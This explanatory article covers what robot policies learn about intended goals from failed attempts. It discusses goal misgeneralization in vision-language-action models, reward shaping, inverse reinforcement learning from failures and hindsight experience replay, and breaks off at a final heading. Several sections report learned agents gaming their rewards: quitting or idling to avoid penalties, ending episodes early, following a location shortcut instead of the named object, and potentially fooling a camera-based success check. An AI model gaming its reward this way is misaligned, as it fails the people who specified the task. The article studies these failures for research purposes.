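# What a Robot Learns About the Intended Goal from Its Own Failed Attempts

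## What would show that a robot has learned what was meant?

In robot learning, a robot acquires a skill from data instead of engineers programming its movements by hand. The data can come from people steering the robot through a task, from simulation, or from the robot's own practice. A robot that practises fails often, and several training methods reuse those failures. This frequently raises the success rate, but it is harder to tell whether the robot has learned the goal its designers meant or only how to avoid whatever marked an attempt as bad, because both can produce the same movements in a familiar scene.

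### Basic terms

A *policy* is the trained function that turns what the robot observes, and the goal it receives, into actions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a | s), a probability distribution over actions a in a situation, or state, s. A *rollout* is one recorded attempt from start to end, that is, the states and actions in order: τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A *reward* is a number that scores what happens along the way. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards,

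J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward fixes what the robot should do, and the algorithm works out how. In this scheme the designers' own idea of the task enters only through the reward.

For robots that handle objects, the reward is often just a *success label*, which is 1 if the rollout completed the task and 0 if it did not. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, write this as R(τ, g), where τ is the rollout and g is the instruction. The same rollout can therefore earn 0 under one instruction and 1 under another. Hindsight relabelling uses this property by replacing the goal of a failed attempt with an outcome the attempt did reach. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes g as an input, so that people can ask it for different outcomes. The goal may be a position,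 a picture of the finished scene or a sentence.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large policy of this kind that takes its goal as a written instruction. Engineers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it further on human demonstrations. One example is π0.6, from the company Physical Intelligence. *RL Token* (2026) says the model takes in up to four camera images, an instruction and the robot's readings of its own body, and outputs 50 actions at a time, enough for one second of movement.

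In *online* training, the robot repeatedly acts with its latest policy, and the algorithm updates the policy from the results. In *offline* training, the algorithm learns from a fixed log of attempts, and the robot makes no new ones until training ends. Value estimates for actions missing from the log can't be tested during offline training, so many offline methods are pessimistic, meaning they give those actions low values. Practice on real robots often falls between the two. *OVOGO* (2026), for example, describes repeated rounds in which each update uses a fixed log and the robot collects new attempts between updates.

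### Why failures matter so much in robotics

Attempts on hardware are expensive because they require time, equipment, energy and people to supervise them and reset the scene, according to the survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026). In *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with a standardised reset procedure, 180 physical trials still took 202 minutes. A single training run in *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 5,040 simulated attempts, which would take about 94 hours on hardware at that pace.

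Most early attempts also fail, so a method that discards failures discards most of the robot's early experience. The starting policy of Luo and colleagues opened the requested drawer in 17.2% of simulated attempts and 10.8% of attempts on a real arm. Xu and colleagues began practice on a new real-world task with a policy that never succeeded. Even a fairly competent robot can spend much of its time failing. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) reports a ten-minute pilot session on a home-built arm in which five of eleven attempts failed, and those five took 56% of the execution time.

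A person or program must also decide which attempts failed. A simulator can report where every object is. On a real robot, the decision is usually made by a person, a program that uses a camera, or a *reward model*, which is a network trained to score attempts. According to *From Rollout to Reset* (2026), rigorous evaluations of real robots still rely on human raters. The *failure signal*, which marks an attempt as bad in training, is therefore often a judgement based on images, and it can be wrong.

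### The red cup and the blue cup

Suppose a robot arm faces a table with a red cup, a blue cup and a tray, and a person tells it to put the red cup on the tray. An attempt can end in four ways: the arm puts the red cup on the tray, puts the blue cup there instead, drops a cup, or does nothing. A success label is 1 for the first outcome and 0 for the other three.

A robot could learn from a failed attempt how the world responds to its actions. If the gripper closes on the rim and the cup slips out, the recording holds information about rims and grip, regardless of the intended goal. This knowledge would be equally useful for moving the blue cup. Gaining it, however, requires working out why the attempt failed. Gao and colleagues use their own cup example to point out that a missed grasp is an outcome and not a cause. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the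 grip unsuitable, or the movement late.

The robot could also learn which outcome the person wants, the red cup on the tray, wherever the cups stand. Or it could learn which events bring a penalty. These are easy to confuse, because a penalty for placing the blue cup seems to teach the robot that the person wants the red one. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) shows the difference in agents that are language models, not robots, and that carry out computer and customer-service tasks. When the agents were penalized for forbidden actions but not rewarded for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every training run, because an agent could avoid every penalty by doing nothing. When the penalty was added to a reward for the outcome, the agents did the tasks and broke far fewer rules. A robot whose only feedback was a penalty for dropped cups would likewise do best by leaving both cups alone.

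Suppose the red cup is always on the left during training, the blue cup is always on the right, and the instruction never changes. At least four rules would then produce flawless behaviour, and they would lead to different behaviour only if the scene or instruction changed. Two of them combine skill at moving cups with a habit tied to location, one avoids a penalised object, and one pursues the intended outcome.

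| Rule the policy follows | Training scene | Person asks for the blue cup | Cups trade places, person asks for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the cup on the left | Red | Red | Blue |
| "Red" means go left, "blue" means go right | Red | Blue | Blue |
| Keep away from the blue cup | Red | Red, or neither | Red |
| Carry the cup the instruction names | Red | Blue | Red |

A perfect score on the training scene supports every row equally. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the character still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "run right" had earned the same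 amount in training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the error, so a little variety in training can remove much of the ambiguity.

Robot training data often lacks that variety. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA without ever showing it an instruction, and the model succeeded on 44.6% of attempts over 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that received instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested already trained VLAs with the instruction deleted. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for the model OpenVLA-OFT and from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, a predecessor of π0.6. Both models dropped to about 10% in the part of LIBERO where one scene serves many tasks and only the instruction distinguishes them.

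### Changing the instruction

"Intent" here means the outcome the designer or user had in mind. A robot has learned it to the extent that its behaviour keeps leading to that outcome when the instruction or the scene changes. This definition implies nothing about the robot's mental life. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) likewise calls behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as solving that task well, without requiring an internal representation of the goal or a "desire" to pursue it. The paper attributes a failure to a wrong goal only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting. If an arm fails a request for the blue cup because it cannot grip it, that failure is not evidence about which goal it learned.

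The simplest test is to leave the cups where they are and ask for the blue one. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran an equivalent test on real robots in six scenes, each time asking for a different object that was visible and within reach. π0.5 completed the new request in 5.8% of trials and completed the old task instead in 74.2%. For GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%.

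The instructions did affect the models. In the simulated object tasks, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success at the original task from 98.2% to 64.9%, and a simple classifier could identify the newly named object from the network's internal activity with high accuracy. Yet this information rarely determined which object the arm took. Evidence that a policy represents a goal internally therefore can't replace observing the robot's behavior.

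A robot may choose the right object and then fumble the task, so Fang and colleagues measure separately how often the gripper touches the named object and how often the robot finishes the task. On new requests in LIBERO scenes, π0.5 touched the right object in 30.8% of attempts and finished in 13.2%. When the researchers removed the object used in the familiar task from one group of scenes, the average rate of correct contact across three VLAs rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. Part of the failure therefore came from a bias toward the familiar object, not from an inability to reach the named one.

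### Swapping the objects

The table includes a policy that ties "red" to the left and "blue" to the right. A test has to swap the cups to expose it. If only the instruction changes, the robot goes right when asked for blue, finds the blue cup there and passes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran this test on six VLAs. They exchanged the requested object with another one, kept the instruction, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five models closed it almost exclusively at the place where the object had stood in training. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. The researchers then left the scene alone and named a different object. Three models went to the location of the scene's original task, as if nothing had changed. The π models mostly went to the place where the newly named object had stood in their training data, even though it now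 stood elsewhere. In their case the word did steer the arm, but it selected a remembered location. (Jiang and colleagues found π0.5 mostly staying with the original object. The two studies used different sets of requests and counted different events, and it is not clear which habit dominates in that model.)

Zhang and colleagues also blocked the direct route by which the instruction influences the actions inside π0.5, but left open the route through the camera image. By a stricter count, reaches to the moved object rose from 29 to 64 out of 200. In the original scenes the block changed almost nothing, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts, so testing only in those scenes would not have revealed the shortcut.

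*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the closest published test to the cup example, which recombined colours with upper and lower positions. In training, the word "red" was paired with a downward movement. When the red object was moved to the top, an earlier GR00T model, N1.6, went for the correct object in only 5% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, although it was perfect when the instruction said "top" or "bottom". A score that far below chance is hard to explain as confusion and fits a policy that consistently follows the wrong rule.

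### Measuring the outcome independently

Both tests assume that someone can tell what the robot did. If the same score is used for training and for the final evaluation, any error in the score stays hidden. For example, if a camera judges the cup task from the side, a policy could learn to hold the red cup in front of the tray and get a full score. Swapping the cups would not reveal the problem, because the policy would still hold up the correct cup. A scale under the tray would show that the cup was not on it.

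Telrandhe and Sharma ran into a milder form of this problem. Their camera program could mistake a cube in mid-air for a cube in the tray, so they made it wait until the cube had stayed almost still for 15 frames. They made two more corrections because a cube resting in the tray could appear to lie outside it from the camera's angle, and because the arm hid the tray at the moment of release. Their policies did not change during the experiment, so they could not learn to exploit these errors. A policy in training shifts toward whatever scores well, including behavior that the program wrongly scores as a success.

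Luo and colleagues train the policy on a reward model's score for each attempt, which is based on camera frames. They judge what the robot did separately, using the simulator's record of joints and contacts, which the reward model never receives. An attempt succeeds if the requested middle drawer opens by at least 54 mm. It is a *wrong-object failure* if the middle drawer doesn't open that far and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further than before. They note that on hardware, where no such record exists, a person can label the videos of one evaluation round by hand.

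Counting wrong-object failures separately is as important as using the separate instrument, because practice can increase both successes and wrong-object failures. If the arm puts the red cup on the tray in sixty attempts out of a hundred, in the other forty it may have dropped the cup or placed a blue one instead. Dropped cups suggest that the robot needs a better grip, while blue cups on the tray suggest that it has learned to do something other than what the person asked.

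## How much does a failure signal say about the goal?

Dropping a cup and placing a blue cup on the tray both score 0. What a robot can learn from that 0 depends on how surprising the score was and which other outcomes would have received it.

### The information in one label

Information theory measures surprise in bits. An event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and an outcome that everyone expected carries almost none. If a policy succeeds with probability p, its success label carries on average

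H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

*bits per sample*, an essay on how language models learn, treats the entropy of a pass-or-fail label as the most that the label can teach. This limit peaks at 1 bit, when half of all attempts succeed. At a 5% success rate, it averages about 0.29 bits per attempt. A success then carries 4.3 bits and a failure only 0.07, so three quarters of the average comes from the few attempts that succeed. If a policy never succeeds, its labels carry no information.

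Only some of this information concerns the goal. Suppose a table holds four objects and five places to put them, which makes 20 possible requests, all equally likely. A learner has to work out from labels alone which one the person has in mind. A failed attempt that put the blue cup on the tray excludes that one request and leaves 19, but an attempt that dropped the cup excludes none, because it would have failed under all 20. A failure excludes only the goals that the attempt would have met, and repeating the same failure excludes nothing new. A person who states the request supplies all 4.3 bits needed to identify it at once.

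A robot learns more from a failure when there are few possible goals. If the person can only want the red cup or the blue cup on the tray, the robot can infer from one failed attempt with the blue cup that the person wants the red one. But it needs a list of possible goals to make that inference, and an ordinary policy has no such list. The training algorithm only makes the recorded actions less likely.

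The label also doesn't show which action went wrong. π0.6 takes 50 actions per second, so the 0.29 bits from a 20-second attempt are spread over 1,000 actions. The problem is more extreme for language models. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that long pass-or-fail tasks yield less than 1 bit per million tokens (the word fragments a model generates).

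Reinforcement learning nevertheless improves language models quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author calls speculative, suggests that this is because the few bits a model gets from reward all concern the task, whereas most of what it learns by predicting text does not. On this account, reinforcement learning works only for a model that can already almost do the task, since a few bits can't change it much. A VLA that starts from human demonstrations may be such a model. The essay also assumes a perfectly specified reward, but even a correct reward can fit several goals, as CoinRun showed.

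### What training does with the label

Many training methods raise the expected reward while charging the policy for moving away from its starting point. The charge is typically β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write π₀(τ) for the probability that the starting policy produces rollout τ, and π(τ) for the probability after training. Training then maximises

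Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log[ π(τ) / π₀(τ) ].

Setting the derivative for each rollout to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] = r(τ)/β plus a constant that is the same for all rollouts. Hence

π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In other words, training multiplies the probability of each rollout by exp(reward/β) and then renormalises. A small β permits large changes. Luo and colleagues take this formula from earlier work on language models and apply it to robot policies.

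Suppose the cup robot initially puts the right cup on the tray in 5% of attempts, puts the wrong cup there in 15%, drops a cup in 50%, and does nothing in 30%. With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies an outcome's probability by e², about 7.4, and a penalty of 1 divides it by the same number, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If only the right cup earns a reward, its value rises from 0.05 to 0.37 while the other outcomes still total 0.95. Dividing 0.37 by the new total of 1.32 gives the right cup a probability of 28%. If the only signal is a penalty for drops, their value falls from 0.50 to 0.07 and the total falls to 0.57, so rescaling raises the probability of every other outcome, including the wrong cup, by the same factor.

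| Outcome | Before training | Reward 1 for the right cup | Penalty 1 for a drop | Both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cup on the tray | 5% | 28% | 9% | 42% |
| Wrong cup on the tray | 15% | 11% | 26% | 17% |
| Cup dropped | 50% | 38% | 12% | 8% |
| Nothing | 30% | 23% | 53% | 34% |

The drop penalty raises success from 5% to 9%. It also raises wrong-cup placements by the same proportion, so they still outnumber correct ones three to one, and the robot now does nothing in more than half of its attempts. With stronger optimisation, as β approaches zero, drops disappear but correct placements level off at 10%, whereas the success reward would take them to 100%.

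A penalty can teach the task as well as a reward can if it covers every way of failing. Subtracting 1 for the wrong cup, for a drop and for doing nothing gives the same 28% as adding 1 for success, because a constant added to every reward cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The signal depends on which outcomes share a score, so penalizing every failure to complete the task differs from penalizing one event, even though a dropped cup earns −1 under both.

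Luo and colleagues show that under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward exceeds the average over all the rollouts it competes with. Under the drop penalty, the overall average is −0.5 and everything except a drop scores 0, so the wrong cup and idleness both become more frequent. Under the success reward, the overall average is 0.05 and only the right cup exceeds it.

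Even the success reward can't distinguish between rollouts that earn the same score. If some successful rollouts came from reaching left and others from looking for red, training raises the probability of both by the same factor. The formula also keeps the probability of an impossible outcome at zero, so a success reward alone can't guide a policy that never succeeds, like the one Xu and colleagues started with on their new task. Hindsight relabelling is one way around this.

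The formula is an idealisation. It treats outcomes as options that a policy can freely exchange, but an arm with a poor grip can't simply swap dropped cups for successes. Training a whole network can also create behaviour that the starting policy never showed, so Luo and colleagues call the formula a first-order description of such training. They ran a stricter test in which training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that steer the policy. After setting the formula's strength to match the reward gained in training, they compared predicted and measured changes in 26 settings. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.79 for success and 0.89 for wrong-object failures.

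Some methods derive the whole signal from failures. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, train a network to measure how much the agent's behaviour differs from past failures, and they reward the difference. They report results competitive with existing methods. Whether such a signal points to the goal depends on which failures were collected. If they include dropping the cup, choosing the wrong cup and doing nothing, success is the main thing left that looks different, but if they include only drops, the robot is also rewarded for standing still.

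### The arm that left the box alone

A success reward gives a beginner little guidance, so engineers often add intermediate scores, a practice they call *reward shaping*. For a robot that has to move an object, an obvious choice is the distance between the object and its target. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, tried this on a simulated arm with three tasks: pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck so that it slides to a spot out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Their standard reward was −1 for every step at which the object was not close enough to the target, and 0 otherwise. They replaced it with rewards of the form

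r = λ |g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ,

where g is the target position and s and s′ are the positions of the object before and after the action. With λ = 0 the robot pays for the remaining distance at each step. With λ = 1 it earns a reward for bringing the object closer and pays for moving it away.

The learning algorithm solved none of the three tasks with any of the distance-based rewards the researchers tried, with or without hindsight relabelling. They also rescaled the distances, clipped large ones and added a term that encouraged the gripper to approach the object, without success. With the standard reward, the same algorithm also failed without relabelling, but it solved all three tasks almost perfectly with it.

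They offer two explanations. First, training optimised a different quantity from the condition for success, which was only whether the object ended up within some radius of the target. Second, a distance-based reward penalises clumsy pushes and so discourages exploration. An agent that can't yet move the box precisely may learn not to touch it at all. They say they noticed this behaviour "in some of our experiments" but give no count.

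A distance-based reward could discourage the robot from touching the box. The best-performing one tested was the negative squared distance to the target. Suppose the box is 20 cm from the target and a beginner's push moves it 5 cm, toward the target half the time and away from it half the time. The squared distance after a push averages (15² + 25²)/2 = 425, compared with 400 if the robot leaves the box alone, so leaving it alone scores better. Under the standard reward, both choices score −1 per step, so the robot can experiment without an extra penalty for bad pushes.

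The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It tested simple reward formulas that use no knowledge of the task, and Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that successful work on hard manipulation had used more complicated rewards. They add that every problem has some reward that makes it easy, though finding one may take as much expertise as scripting the policy directly. Their results show that these particular rewards failed. They observed the robot avoiding the box, which plausibly contributed to the failure, but they did not measure this.

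### When giving up pays

In those experiments every attempt ran for a set number of steps, and the arm couldn't cut one short. If a robot can end an attempt, a failure signal may make quitting the best available policy. Suppose each step costs 1, an attempt lasts T steps and succeeds with probability p, and any failure, including quitting, costs a further C. The expected scores are

trying: −T − (1 − p)C,
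quitting at once: −C.

Trying is better only if pC > T. For an attempt of 200 steps with C = 300, the robot must expect to succeed more than 67% of the time. Raising C to 2,000 lowers the threshold to 10%. For the cup robot, with its 5% success rate, trying is better only if the penalty is above 4,000. If C is below 200, even a robot that always succeeds does better by quitting. A policy performs worst early in training. If it learns to quit at that stage, it stops making the attempts that could have raised p.

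If the robot can't end the episode, an idle robot also receives the penalty for all T steps and scores −T − C. Trying then scores pC higher on average, which is positive whenever there is any chance of success. A weaker form of the problem remains if moving is penalized more than standing still, because of energy use or the risk of a fall. With an extra penalty of e per step of movement, trying beats idling only if pC > eT.

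Engineers often end a simulated attempt when the robot falls over or leaves the permitted area, because this saves computing time. Unless they arrange otherwise, the learning algorithm then counts all later rewards as zero, so a robot that would otherwise receive only penalties can improve its score by failing early. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examined this with a simulated pendulum that a controller must keep upright. When the score consisted of penalties and the episode ended at a large tilt, a false optimum appeared in which the controller drove the pendulum to the tilt limit, where the penalties stopped. Adding a penalty for termination, or a bonus for every step before it, mitigated the problem. When rewards were never negative, early termination instead removed a false optimum in which the pendulum hung downwards. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement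 Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) also warns about agents that end episodes early to avoid penalties, and about agents that stay just outside the region where an episode would end and collect low rewards there.

A bonus for staying in the episode makes quitting less attractive, but an idle agent collects it too. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes a competition to train a simulated body to walk. One entrant reported that the original reward penalized not moving so lightly that agents were "satisfied with standing still". The entrant multiplied the penalty by eight and capped it at 12, so standing still scored slightly below zero, while walking at the correct speed still scored 10. *Robust and Versatile Bipedal Jumping Control through Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar risk for a two-legged robot that must jump to a target. The robot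 may just stand or jump in place, because that quickly improves its score while it is still failing to land stably.

Discounting can make a robot delay acting instead of not acting at all. The legged robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) earned its main reward for being at a target at the end of the episode and received penalties throughout, which were larger while it walked. The policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run. For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the episode lasts 200 steps, and the robot must walk for 50 steps with a penalty of 1 per step. The total discounted penalty is 39.5 if it walks immediately, but only 8.7 if it starts at step 150. The robot still pursued its target, so the penalties changed only its timing. The paper's remedy is a separate penalty for stalling.

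In the most recent case, *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to cross obstacles such as stepping stones and narrow beams. Their reward function encourages matching a commanded speed and penalises behaviour that leads to a fall or collision. On the hardest terrain, a policy trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling, and with the basic speed reward alone it never crossed. They added a bonus for any forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed, which lets the robot slow down for an obstacle as long as it keeps advancing.

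Apart from the pendulum analysis, most of this evidence comes from engineers explaining why they added a term to a reward, and they don't report how often the behaviour occurred. They all changed the reward for inaction or progress, because the idle policies were already responding well to the signal they had. For instance, the robot could not have learned from Chen and colleagues' fall penalty that it was supposed to reach the other side.

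### Inferring a reward from failed demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Usually the behaviour comes from an expert, and many different rewards fit it equally well. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, use failed demonstrations to narrow the choice. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation,

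R(s, a) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(s, a).

A feature φₖ might be 1 when the robot is next to an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The algorithm counts how often each feature occurs in the successful demonstrations, in the failed ones and in attempts by the current policy. It then searches for a policy whose counts match those of the successes and differ from those of the failures, but which is otherwise as random as possible.

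Each weight has two parts. The part that comes from the successes changes gradually until the policy matches them. The part that comes from the failures is

wₖ(failure) = (μₖ(policy) − μₖ(failures)) / λ,

where μₖ is the average count of feature k and λ sets how strongly the failures count. If the failed demonstrations hit an obstacle 0.8 times per attempt and the current policy hits it 0.3 times, then with λ = 1 the obstacle gets a weight of −0.5. The next policy will avoid it more. The algorithm starts with a large λ, which nearly ignores the failures, and lowers it step by step to keep the learning stable.

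Shiarlis and colleagues recognise that a failed attempt may have been wrong entirely or in only one feature. The successful demonstrations resolve much of this ambiguity. When successes and failures share a feature, such as moving toward the target, the policy still learns it from the successes, and the failures have little influence. In one simulated navigation test, the failed demonstrations reached the target but also hit the obstacle, and the method still learned better than a version that used successes alone. In another, the successes showed only how to reach the target and the failures showed only collisions. From the two together, the method learned to reach the target and avoid the obstacle.

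However, the failures in these tests were unlike those of a robot that is practising. In simulation, they came from policies that optimised a different reward, such as one that rewards collisions. In the test with data from a real telepresence robot, an expert drove the robot properly in 47 runs, but the 59 failures were recorded in a simulator, where someone deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. A deliberate collision shows clearly what to avoid, whereas an accidental miss, such as a cup that lands a centimetre short of the tray, resembles a success in most respects. These experiments don't show how well the method would handle such misses.

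The method therefore needs someone to label each demonstration and supply some successes. The features must include whatever separates the intended outcome from the others. If they describe a cup's position but not its colour, no choice of weights can express a preference for red cups. The failures must also differ from the successes in ways that matter to the task. If every failed demonstration took place in a dim room and lighting was among the features, the algorithm could learn to value bright rooms.

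Other methods make different assumptions about how a failure relates to the goal. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), an earlier method by Grollman and Billard requires a person to sort failed attempts into those that overshoot the goal and those that undershoot it. The failures then help locate the goal, which must lie between the two groups, but the method works only for tasks where "too far" and "not far enough" make sense. Xie, Li and colleagues, in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn failed grasps into linear inequalities, each of which restricts the possible rewards to one side of a boundary. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) comes closest to the case of a practising robot, because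 it uses the learner's own failures as evidence of "what not to do", alongside an expert's demonstrations and subgoals.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards without successful examples, using a declared limit ε on how bad each demonstrator could be. The limit ranges from 0, meaning optimal, to 1, the largest possible shortfall. The method keeps every reward under which all demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set, and Kim and colleagues prove that imperfect demonstrators can jointly identify the right rewards if their behaviour covers enough of the alternatives. But a demonstrator with ε = 1 excludes nothing, and a limit set too low can exclude the true reward. Even correct limits cannot exclude a reward that is the same for every action, since all behaviour is optimal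 under it, so the method needs extra restrictions to rule out such rewards. Kim and colleagues tested it on grid worlds and language models, not on robots.

*Track-and-Complete* (2026) trains a simulated humanoid from a single video of a person failing at a task. The humanoid imitates the part of the motion that was still useful before the failure. A vision-language model, already trained on images and text, infers what the person was trying to do and writes a reward for completing it. Much of the information about the goal therefore comes from outside the video, from what the model learned in training about what people usually want. The video also provides some, because the person was attempting the task, and even a failed reach for the red cup shows which cup they wanted. A robot's own failed reach shows only where its current policy sent the arm. If that policy is aimed at the wrong goal,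 information about the right one has to come from a label, an instruction or another model.

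## What does a robot learn when a failure is relabelled as a success?

Hindsight relabelling lets a robot learn from a misdirected attempt. A hockey shot that misses the net to the right would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Andrychowicz and colleagues use this example to introduce *hindsight experience replay* (HER). In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of learning about many goals from one experience back to 1993, and describe HER as the ubiquitous form of relabelling for tasks with a yes-or-no reward.

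### How the method works

The designers first decide what can be a goal. For every goal g they supply a test, which is 1 if a state satisfies g and 0 if it doesn't. They also supply a map m that takes any state s and returns a goal m(s) which that state satisfies. In the 2017 experiments with a simulated arm, a goal was a target position for an object, the test asked whether the object was close enough to the target, and m(s) was simply the object's position. Training of the goal-conditioned policy then repeats four steps:

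1. The algorithm picks a goal g and a starting scene, and the robot attempts g.
2. The algorithm stores every transition (a state, the action taken and the next state) together with g and a reward, which is 0 if the next state satisfies g and −1 if it does not.
3. It picks one or more substitute goals from the outcomes that the attempt reached, recalculates the reward of each transition under the substitute, and stores the transition again with that goal and reward.
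4. It draws random batches from everything stored so far and updates the policy, along with a network that estimates how much reward will follow each action under each goal.

The last step needs an *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. Swapping the goal afterwards is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot takes but not how the objects respond to them.

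There are several ways to choose the substitute goals. Suppose the robot has to push a box to the 30 cm mark, but the box moves to 5 cm, then to 10, and stops at 12. The "final" strategy stores each transition once more, with 12 cm as the goal. The "future" strategy picks k states at random from later in the same attempt, so the push from 5 to 10 cm might get copies with 10 or 12 cm as the goal. Both strategies also keep the original record, with 30 cm as the goal and a reward of −1 at every step.

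### Thirteen bits and fifty bits

Andrychowicz and colleagues first demonstrate the method on a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It receives −1 for every step until the rows match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent will practically never reach the target and will only receive rewards of −1. Encouraging it to visit more varied rows would not help much, because there are too many.

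A standard algorithm called DQN solved this problem for up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible rows. With HER, it easily solved it for up to 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ rows. The agent can't have visited more than a tiny fraction of those. But the same rule works for every target (flip a bit that differs from it), and each relabelled attempt is an example of reaching some target. A network that learns the rule from the rows it reached can apply it to rows it never reached.

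The example also suits the method unusually well, because any row can be a goal, all goals are equally hard on average, and the map m returns each state unchanged as its goal.

### The robot results of 2017

HER's near-perfect results on the arm's pushing, sliding and lifting tasks are averages over five training runs with different random seeds. An attempt counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or within 20 cm for sliding. When the researchers replaced relabelling with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, the arm made some progress only on the sliding task.

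"Hindsight Experience Replay" compared four sources of substitute goals. The "future" strategy, which replays each record with k states reached later in the same attempt, did best on every task when k was 4 or 8, and it was the only strategy that solved sliding almost perfectly. Goals drawn at random from all of training did worst. Raising k above 8 reduced performance because too few of the stored records then carried the goal the robot had been given.

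The researchers couldn't train a policy to lift the box until they started half of the attempts from a recorded state in which the gripper already held it. They later found this was unnecessary if some of the targets lay on the table. The difficulty makes sense because relabelling can only substitute goals that some attempt has reached. If the box never leaves the table, none of those goals will be in the air.

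In another test, every attempt had the same goal. HER still did much better than the same algorithm without it, even though nobody wanted the robot to reach any of the substitute goals. Learning was even faster when the commanded goals varied, so the paper recommends training on several goals even if only one of them matters.

Finally, the researchers ran the lifting policy on a physical arm without further training, using a separate network to estimate the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in only two of five trials because it had trained on exact positions and couldn't tolerate small errors in the estimate. After the researchers retrained it in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in five of five. Ten trials are very few by current standards. The researchers, rather than the robot, also worked out why the arm had missed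 and fixed the problem by changing the simulation.

### Where the intended goal comes from

Relabelling teaches a robot how to bring about outcomes, but the robot has to learn which outcome the person wants from another source. If the person asks for the red cup on the tray and the arm puts the blue cup there, HER stores substitute records that depend only on what happened. It would have stored the same records if the person had asked for the blue cup, or for nothing. The request remains in the original record, but the reward of −1 at every step shows only that this attempt was wrong.

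What the robot learns from the substitute goals depends on the map m. If m gives the colour of the cup on the tray, the attempt becomes a successful example of "blue cup on the tray", which the robot can use when someone asks for the blue cup. If m gives only the position of the red cup, the attempt becomes an example of leaving the red cup where it was. If m and the test detect only that some cup is on the tray, the original record already counts as a success, so there is no failure to relabel. Further practice would not reveal that mistake, because the test scores every attempt in the same way.

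A less obvious gap of this kind concerns time. Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an object can slide through the target position without stopping. They count an attempt as successful only if the object is at the goal when the attempt ends, and their agents have to learn to keep it there. A designer who wants the object to stay at the goal has to include that in the definition of success.

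So HER takes the intended goal as given. The designers specify it through the map and the test, and the user specifies it by choosing the goal input. This is reasonable when the goal is a position in space, because a person can give the exact coordinates.

Relabelling can still train a policy to use the goal it receives, but only if attempts from the same scene end in different places. HER then turns those attempts into examples with different goals, and a policy that ignores the goal can't fit them all. If an arm always takes the cup on the left, every substitute goal involves that cup, so the policy can fit all the examples by going left whatever the goal is.

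### Luck that looks like skill

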